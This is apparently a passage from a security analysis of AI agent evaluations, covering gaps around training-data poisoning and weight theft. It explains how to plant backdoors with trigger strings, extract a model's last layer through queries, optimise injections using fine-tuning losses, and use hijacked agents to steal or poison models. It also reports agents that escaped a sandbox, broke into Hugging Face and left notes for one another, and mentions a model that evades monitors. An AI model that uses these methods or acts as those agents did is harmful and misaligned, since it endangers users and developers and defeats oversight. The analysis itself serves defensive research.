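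Closing that gap requires checks on the client's side. Unit 42 recommends comparing each request from a remote agent with the user's original task and ending the session if they diverge. This would probably catch a request to buy shares when the user asked for a news briefing. It might miss a request to see the user's portfolio to tailor the briefing, because that request is on topic even though it would leak private data.

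A stronger measure is to have the user approve sensitive actions in a part of the application that the model can't write to. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the design of the interface to each developer. The WhatsApp case shows why that design matters. A confirmation box for Maria's assistant would need to show the full message, the recipient's name if known, and which company's agent or tool had prompted the action. The host would also have to ask her again whenever an approved tool's description changed.

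## What agent evaluations miss when poisoned training data is out of scope

Evaluators of agents usually let the attacker write some of what the model reads, but assume that nobody tampered with its training. A low attack success rate therefore shows that the model resists the hostile text in the test, but not that it is free of backdoors planted during training.

### What the attacker may control

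| Evaluation | What the attacker controls | Training data and weights |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues | Text in marked places inside tool results | No mention in the main text |
| The 2025 competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Chat messages, and text planted in outside data | Not among the two "primary attack vectors" |
| The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, by Dziemian and colleagues | One passage in one outside source | Outside the stated threat model |
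| Robustness tests of GPT-6 Astra, by OpenAI | Jailbreak prompts, users' messages and third-party content | Covered briefly elsewhere in the card |

AgentDojo's simulated world contains placeholders for hostile text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes them as sitting "where untrusted data would naturally appear", such as the body of an email. An attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder, so the attacker can act only after the model has been trained.

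Dziemian and colleagues are the most explicit about scope. Their attacker "controls a fixed portion of a single external data source", and the upper bound they claim for single-turn vulnerability assumes that the training data was not poisoned. Someone who knew the trigger for a backdoor in one of the 13 models would have an advantage that no contestant had.

The system cards discuss training data separately from attacks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes "diverse datasets" and a filtering pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information, but that passage doesn't mention planted documents. The card also attributes Astra's better alignment to the composition of its pre-training data, but this concerns data OpenAI chose to include, not data an outsider might have added. It describes encryption and access controls for checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as part of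 internal security. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a separate section on model data and training.

Outsiders can tamper with training data in several ways. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed GPT-5.2's training data sources as the public internet, third-party partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. An attacker could publish a web page, compromise a partner or take a job as a trainer.

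Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes agentic safety as vulnerability to "malicious attacks in agentic contexts". A triggered backdoor would fit that description, but the results in Anthropic's summary come from a prompt injection benchmark and coding and computer-use tests. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share one model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so a backdoor in its weights would be in both products.

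### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption an attacker needs more poisoned text to compromise a larger model, and the largest ones look fairly safe.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes.

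Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

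The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them from poisoning. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and one person could write that many web pages. If poisoning had required 0.1% of the tokens, the older figure, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length, which few attackers could place.

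Souly and colleagues then taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, not on their share of the data. Phrases that only resembled the trigger seldom set off the backdoor.

### How far the result reaches

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. Gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker who wanted money or data would need the model to do something purposeful. The researchers say more complex behaviours may need more examples, and they name backdoors that make agents take malicious actions as a subject for future work.

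The researchers also put the documents directly into the training set, so the documents didn't have to get past a developer's filters. Pages full of random tokens would probably be among the easiest to filter out, though a poisoner with a subtler goal could write pages that look normal.

The safety training that follows pretraining (the initial training on text) might also remove a backdoor. In the German experiment, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text slowly weakened the effect. How fast it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why.

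Evidence from other groups is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived such training, but only in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another, backdoors survived more often in larger models, but the researchers hadn't planted them during pretraining. Chu cites the more recent NeuroStrike (2026), an attack on individual neurons that survives training on human feedback. NeuroStrike tampers with neurons rather than adding documents to a dataset, so its survival shows little about the 250 poisoned documents.

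Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a poisoning attack from start to finish. Their result is strong evidence that a model's size doesn't protect it from poisoning, but much weaker evidence about what it would take to hijack a commercial agent.

Their last experiment comes closer to a dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request, in effect training a jailbreak into it. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they trained it through the company's public fine-tuning service. The poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard ability tests, so neither kind of test would have exposed the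 jailbreak.

### Backdoors in an agent's training traces

A backdoor in an agent has to produce a tool call. Training traces are a natural place to plant such a backdoor. A trace records the user's request, the tool calls, their results and the final answer from one run. Developers can train a new model to imitate the runs that went well.

An attacker could publish poisoned traces in a public dataset, or leave a hostile page where a developer's agent will read it while producing traces. Suppose the page gets the agent to send data to an outside address, and the agent then finishes its task correctly. If the developer keeps every run that completed the task, the leak becomes a training example for the next model. The Log-To-Leak experiments showed that agents can leak data this way and still do what the user asked. A brief injection could therefore have a lasting effect on the next model,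 although a single trace would be unlikely to change it much.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to traces, because a trace is longer than a web page, teaches a sequence of decisions, and enters training at a later stage. The fine-tuning results suggest only that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned traces rather than their percentage of the data, so adding clean traces would not reduce the risk.

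Chu's survey found little published work on the subject by April 2026. Its count of papers on backdoors and similar attacks in the trained model itself rose from two to six in the last year of the search. One of the new papers, the BackdoorLLM benchmark, includes backdoors that take over a model's written reasoning, which many agents produce before they call a tool. Chu found no defence against attacks on tool use whose payloads are in weights or training data. The survey includes only 18 papers on defences and leaves out most industry reports, so developers may have defences that it missed.

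### When a web page supplies the trigger

Poisoning and interaction-level attacks work well together. Suppose a poisoner has trained the model behind Maria's assistant to forward recent mail to a certain address whenever it reads a specific meaningless string. The poisoner then sends Maria a newsletter with the string in its footer. When she asks the assistant what came in today, it opens the newsletter, and its next tool call forwards her mail.

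The newsletter, like the poisoner's ticket to the furniture retailer, contains no instruction for a detector to find, but a gate that checks recipients could still block the call.

| | Context without the trigger | Context with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights θ | Normal behaviour | Normal behaviour, because the string means nothing to the model |
| Poisoned weights θ′ | Normal behaviour | Harmful tool call |

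An injection benchmark adds hostile instructions to the context but not the poisoner's trigger, so it tests only how a model behaves when the trigger is absent. If the poisoned model behaves like the clean model under those conditions, as the poisoner intends, both get the same score.

Agents also make secret triggers more useful. Because an agent reads strangers' mail and web pages, the poisoner can choose when to deliver the trigger to somebody else's assistant. If a chatbot reads only what its user types, the poisoner has to type the trigger or wait for a victim to type it.

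### The odds of finding a trigger by accident

A large test might include the trigger by chance. If the trigger appears independently in one context in a million, the probability that the Arena's 272,000 attempts include it at least once is 1 − 0.999999^272,000, or about 24%. But contestants spread those attempts over 13 models. If only one model has the backdoor, only the attempts on that model count, so the probability is lower.

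| Test | Contexts | Chance of containing a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's security tests, run once | 629 | 0.06% |
| The Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 only | About 12,000 | 1.2% |
| The Arena, all 13 models | About 272,000 | 24% |
| The 2025 competition, all 22 models | About 1.8 million | 83% |

The last two rows apply only if every model in the competition has the same backdoor, for instance because the developers all collected the same poisoned pages. Testers would need about 3 million contexts to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger in one particular model.

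Even these figures are optimistic, because the Arena's attempts all started from the same 41 prepared conversations, so the contexts were far from independent. Testers could also trigger a backdoor without noticing, since the program that judged each attempt looked for only one target action. If the goal was to open a garage door and the agent forwarded a mailbox instead, the attempt would normally count as a failed attack. If testers noticed one triggered backdoor in ten, the 24% would fall to 2.7%.

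In use, agents that read outside content 100 million times a month would encounter the same one-in-a-million trigger phrase about 100 times. A poisoner who picks such a phrase doesn't have to get it in front of the agent, but runs some risk that testers or users will find it by chance.

Using a secret random string as the trigger removes nearly all of that risk. Ten letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, can form about 8.4 × 10^17 different strings. Even if each of the Arena's 272,000 contexts held 30,000 characters of random text, the chance that one of them contained the right string would be about one in 100 million. A near match wouldn't activate the backdoor if it is as precise as the one in the German experiment. More testing of the same kind is very unlikely to find such a trigger.

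### Reasons to leave poisoning out

Different people are often responsible for defending against prompt injection and data poisoning. A retailer that rents a model can restrict its assistant's tools and test what happens when a customer sends a hostile attachment. It can't inspect the developer's training data, so it couldn't act on the result of a test that mixed in poisoning.

Evaluations also leave out poisoning because it is expensive to study. An injection test needs only access to a finished model, but Souly and colleagues had to train dozens of models to study poisoning during pretraining, all far smaller than the ones companies sell. Gray Swan's competitions tested commercial models from several companies, which were unlikely to agree to supply poisoned versions.

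Keeping training fixed also makes the measurement easier to interpret. If an agent makes a payment after reading an email, researchers can use AgentDojo to test whether the email caused it by running the same user task with and without the hostile text. An unknown backdoor in the model would add a second possible cause.

Some safeguards may also catch a backdoor that nobody tested for. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra in its products for misaligned behaviour, and such a monitor could flag a strange transfer whatever caused it. However, OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, and a backdoor built to evade monitoring might be at least as successful.

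These are good reasons for a benchmark to measure one thing at a time. They don't justify reading the result as the chance that an attacker can take over the agent. Let *b* be the probability that the model has a backdoor whose trigger the attacker knows. If *a*₀ is the success rate of ordinary injections and *a*₁ the success rate with the trigger, the attacker's overall chance is

(1 − *b*) × *a*₀ + *b* × *a*₁

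A benchmark estimates *a*₀ and treats *b* as zero. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.1% and *a*₁ is 90%. If ordinary injections succeed 0.5% of the time, the overall chance is 0.59%, so leaving out poisoning makes little difference. If developers cut the injection rate to 0.05%, the overall chance is 0.14%, nearly three times the benchmark's figure. Leaving out poisoning therefore matters more as models get better at resisting ordinary injections.

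The average also hides how the losses would be distributed. Ordinary injections affect only some users. Most models would have no backdoor, but in the rare case that one did, all of its customers would be exposed at once.

Nobody has a good estimate of *b*. It may be tiny for a developer that screens its data carefully, and an evaluator of someone else's model can reasonably set it aside with a sentence saying so. That is harder to justify in a developer's release card, because the developer chose the data, trained the model and ran the injection tests, so only it can examine both terms. Customers also look to the card for an overall judgement of safety.

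### Tests that could fill the gap

The easiest test would be to fine-tune an open model with a known backdoor, so that a trigger leads to a harmful tool call, and then run it in AgentDojo with the trigger in the placeholders instead of an instruction. AgentDojo allows this because an attack function can return any text. Running the clean model on the same contexts would fill all four cells of the table above. AgentDojo can also give the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user task, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes. This would distinguish a backdoor that failed from an agent that wasn't capable of doing the harm.

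Such a test would show which detectors, monitors and gates stop a triggered action, but not how easily an outsider could plant the backdoor. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the 250-document experiment with traces instead of documents, vary the number of poisoned traces and the complexity of the action, and then put the model through realistic safety training. The goal would be to find the smallest number of poisoned traces whose effect survives that training.

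A third kind of test would measure whether auditors can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One team plants backdoors in some models and leaves others clean, and a second team tries to identify the backdoored ones. Rando and colleagues organised a competition in 2024 to find jailbreak backdoors in trained models, and an agent version could require entrants to identify both the trigger and the tool call it causes. The organisers should report false alarms along with the backdoors found, because a team could catch every backdoored model by flagging all of them. The results would apply only to backdoors similar to the planted ones.

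Developers could also state in a card whether they filter training data for planted material and whether they train on traces from agents that read the open web. Filtering has limits, however. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a chosen prompt without including the prompt in the training data, so a developer could search every document for the prompt and find nothing.

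## What agent evaluations miss when weight theft is out of scope

An agent evaluation normally tests the model through the developer's interface or a finished product, but a thief with a copy of the weights needs neither. A success rate measured through the interface, with the safeguards on, therefore doesn't measure how the stolen copy will behave. The theft may also make that rate unreliable for the original model, because the thief can practise on an exact copy before attacking somebody else's agent.

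### What a thief can do with a copy

On a developer's service, each attempt leaves a record, and an attacker who makes too many suspicious ones can lose their account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several protections of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, and the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. These measures only work when requests pass through OpenAI's servers. Someone who has stolen the weights can try as many wordings as they like in private, without being banned or having the weaknesses they find fixed.

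Some published figures would apply to a stolen copy at first, because OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 91.5% figure was also measured without those safeguards, a stolen Astra would at first refuse at about the same rate.

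The thief could then fine-tune the copy until it stopped refusing. Souly and colleagues used this kind of fine-tuning to plant their jailbreak backdoor, but the thief would leave out the trigger. Fine-tuning a leading model takes more computing power than theirs did, but far less than training one from scratch.

Holding the weights also allows a more systematic search for attack text. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, write the attacker's problem as a minimisation, which in simplified notation is

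x* = argmin_x [−log P_θ(y | c + x)]

Here *c* is the part of the context the attacker doesn't control, *x* is the attack text, and *y* is the output the attacker wants, such as a payment call. The quantity in brackets is the loss, which is small when the model is likely to produce *y*. An attacker can't try every possible text, but can use gradients to find token replacements likely to lower the loss. An attacker with the weights (white-box access) can compute both the loss and the gradients. One with grey-box access sees only the loss or some of the probabilities, and one with black-box access sees only the model's answers.

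| What the developer measured | Does it apply to a stolen copy? |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of the product, safeguards on | No |
| Jailbreaks of the model alone | Until the thief retrains it |
| Indirect injections against the model | At first, but the thief decides what the copy reads |

### Recovering one layer through queries

An attacker can obtain some of a model's weights without breaking into a server. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with queries that cost less than $20 in total.

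The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

For a prompt *p*, g(p) is a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, z is a list of *l* scores, and W is an *l* × *h* table of weights. In the open model LLaMA 65B, *h* is 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. Because the 32,000 scores are computed from 8,192 numbers, the score lists for different prompts can vary in at most 8,192 independent directions. An attacker who collects slightly more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting those directions. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

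OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose, a feature meant for steering the output. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fifth token used as a reference, and subtracted the known increase. Repeating this gave them every token's score, up to a constant that doesn't matter.

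| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate only) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate only) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate only) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths. For the last three models, the researchers estimated the cost of taking the full layer but didn't take it, to protect the weights.

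Recovering one layer does not give an attacker a working model. In LLaMA 65B, W contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, and write that knowing the last one seems to have no immediate practical consequences. Their result may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so widely about calculating weights from a model's answers, since part of the job turned out to be cheap and nobody has shown how to do the rest.

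OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers privately reported the attack, and the changes prevented it or made it more expensive. A provider can, for example, refuse requests that both raise tokens' scores and ask for probabilities. That alone makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack remains possible because an attacker can still adjust the scores until the model outputs a chosen token, then infer the original scores from the adjustments. An agent evaluation would have missed the attack because random prompts don't make a model do anything forbidden.

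### Distillation campaigns

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing, fidelity and accuracy. A copy has high fidelity if it gives the same output as the original on every input, and high accuracy if it performs as well as the original on a chosen kind of task. The goal of distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is accuracy. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but in 2026 several US developers accused Chinese competitors of distilling theirs without permission.

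In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns that month, according to Lawfare. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest, in which it observed more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. (Lawfare's earlier figure of 28.8 million covers an overlapping period, so the two shouldn't be added together.)

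Alibaba's software added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba then used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models. Another laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A low success rate was enough because the laboratory could use one working technique in any number of later requests.

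In a joint advisory on distillation, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), support the general accusation. They name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's details need caution, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Anthropic is reporting on competitors, and the number of exchanges measures how much they collected, not how much their models improved.

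The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers could interfere with safety research, because an outside evaluator who sends thousands of automated requests may look like a distiller. The evaluator might then test altered answers without knowing it.

Even a successful imitation gives an attacker less than stealing the model would. It captures only some of the original's behaviour, on the kinds of task the imitator collected, and may miss abilities or weaknesses that the imitator's questions didn't bring out. A thief has the whole model from the first day and can compute its gradients, which an imitator can't do. The imitator also needs a model to train and the computing power to train it, whereas the thief needs only enough computing power to run the copy.

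The two cases are more alike when it comes to misuse. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. It also says its research found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects. Evaluators would have to test the distilled model itself for both prompt injection and jailbreaks, because Claude's scores don't apply to it.

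### Using a fine-tuning service in place of the weights

A thief may also want to attack agents that run on the original model. The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (2023), repeatedly replaces single tokens in an attack text and keeps the replacements that lower the loss. Its developers found that some texts optimised on open models also worked on commercial chatbots of the time, so an attacker could use gradients from one model against another. Those chatbots are now obsolete, and later work offered a way to search for attack texts on the closed model itself.

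Labunets and colleagues did this with the fine-tuning service for Google's Gemini, which let customers train a model further on their own examples and reported the training loss at each step. The researchers submitted examples that paired a possible attack text with the output they wanted, and set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model. The reported loss then showed roughly how likely the existing model was to produce that output.

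The service returned the losses in shuffled order, so the researchers first had to recover the original order. They submitted copies of a prompt with increasingly garbled answers, which should have steadily increasing losses. The service used the same shuffle for every training set of a given size, so they could reuse the order they recovered. They misplaced about 7–8% of the positions.

They then took 40 existing indirect injections and added 20 adjustable tokens before each one and 20 after it. In each of 45 rounds, they chose a position to change and compared 1,000 versions of the text. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

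| Target | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

Slightly more than half of the improvement came from the losses. The rest came from making many changes and keeping the best result, which an attacker can do without any special access. The search cost less than $10 for all the attacks, but it took about 15 hours per injection for the older model and 60 for the newer one. Attacks that tried to send the user to a phishing site for a password reset succeeded in only about 10% of cases on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro.

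The optimised texts often worked on other Gemini models too. Those made for 1.0 Pro succeeded about half the time on 1.5 Flash, compared with less than 30% for the original injections. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, they succeeded 86.5% of the time, only slightly more than the texts from the random search (82.5%), so their success there can't be attributed to the losses.

Google closed this route in April 2025 by ruling out very low learning rates and requiring the service to process at least four examples together. Grouping the examples stops an attacker from matching a loss to a single text. The changes also gave customers less control over their training. The fix protects a model only if attackers have to reach it through Google. Someone with the weights can calculate the loss directly, without the service's noise, shuffling or delays.

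### How much white-box access helps against the original

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. These results seem to suggest the opposite, but the contest didn't test white-box search, because contestants submitted their attacks through a web interface with no access to Qwen's gradients.

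A thief would also practise on the target model itself rather than a weaker one. The closest evidence comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran successful attacks on the same model each had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A thief could do better by testing each attack hundreds of times in private and using only those that nearly always worked. But the reruns repeated the original conversation exactly, whereas a thief would have to guess the victim's system prompt and tools.

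A thief may gain less from having the model's gradients than from being able to make unlimited attempts. Labunets and colleagues cite a Google report in which an automated search with internal access and 15 million queries found attacks that succeeded only 0% to 9% of the time. That search looked for texts that worked in many situations, which is harder than fitting a text to one. When Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, the most successful automated attacks used search or reinforcement learning. Neither method needs the target model's gradients, but both need a great many attempts.

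Developers could measure how much stolen weights would help an attacker, because they already have the weights. They could optimise attacks with full access to the model, then try them on the finished product with its safeguards on. The success rate would estimate the danger to customers if someone stole the model, which ordinary release tests don't measure.

### From a hijacked agent to the weights

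Prompt injection could also be the first step in a theft. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that agents deployed inside an organisation can pose insider threats, and lists prompt injection among the key ways to attack them. AI developers use agents for their own programming and research, so some of these agents work near checkpoints and training data.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to find out why a training job keeps crashing. The agent looks up the error message and opens a public bug report in which an attacker has planted instructions. If the agent follows them and has the necessary permissions, it could copy a checkpoint to an outside server or add files to a training dataset. Prompt injection would then have led to weight theft in the first case and data poisoning in the second.

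Poisoning through an agent looks easier than stealing weights through one. Copying out terabytes of weights takes time and creates traffic that somebody may notice, while an agent could write 250 documents, enough for the gibberish backdoor, in seconds. An attacker who wants the weights might therefore do better to have the agent leak a password, which is only a few characters long, and then steal the weights by other means.

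There is no publicly known case of a prompt-injected agent stealing a developer's weights or poisoning its training data. The closest known incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026 and did not involve injection. OpenAI's technical report describes agents taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment, with production safeguards off. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test.

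The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI calls these actions an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tasks. The incident shows that agents running inside a developer could get past its isolation controls. An attacker's instructions could also lead agents to attempt this.

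It also revealed a possible route for injection. The agents had used the package service as a message board, leaving requests, credentials and commands for one another. Later agents found and used these notes. If an outsider had hijacked one agent, that agent could have left hostile instructions for the rest. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop.

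### How OpenAI protects Astra's checkpoints

After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation, network controls and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August.

Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes additional measures for the model's internal use. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened the controls on who can access them. It monitors everything the model does with tools, including its written reasoning, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. A new model must pass an alignment evaluation before anyone uses it internally, and its use is then restricted for a period. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet these requirements.

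Encryption protects a checkpoint from an intruder who reaches the storage without the key. It protects less against a hijacked agent whose job includes loading the model, because that agent may be able to use the key. The agent would still have to get the weights past the network controls and monitors. The alignment evaluation tests whether a model misbehaves of its own accord, so a model could pass it and still follow an attacker's instructions in a bug report.

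Monitoring could catch a hijacked agent, but an injection can include an instruction to evade the monitors, and Astra can sometimes evade them. OpenAI could test this by giving an agent a realistic research task, a worthless file labelled as a checkpoint and a hostile web page. The test would count how often the file left the network and how often the monitors stopped it in time. A second version could check whether the agent added documents to a dummy training set.
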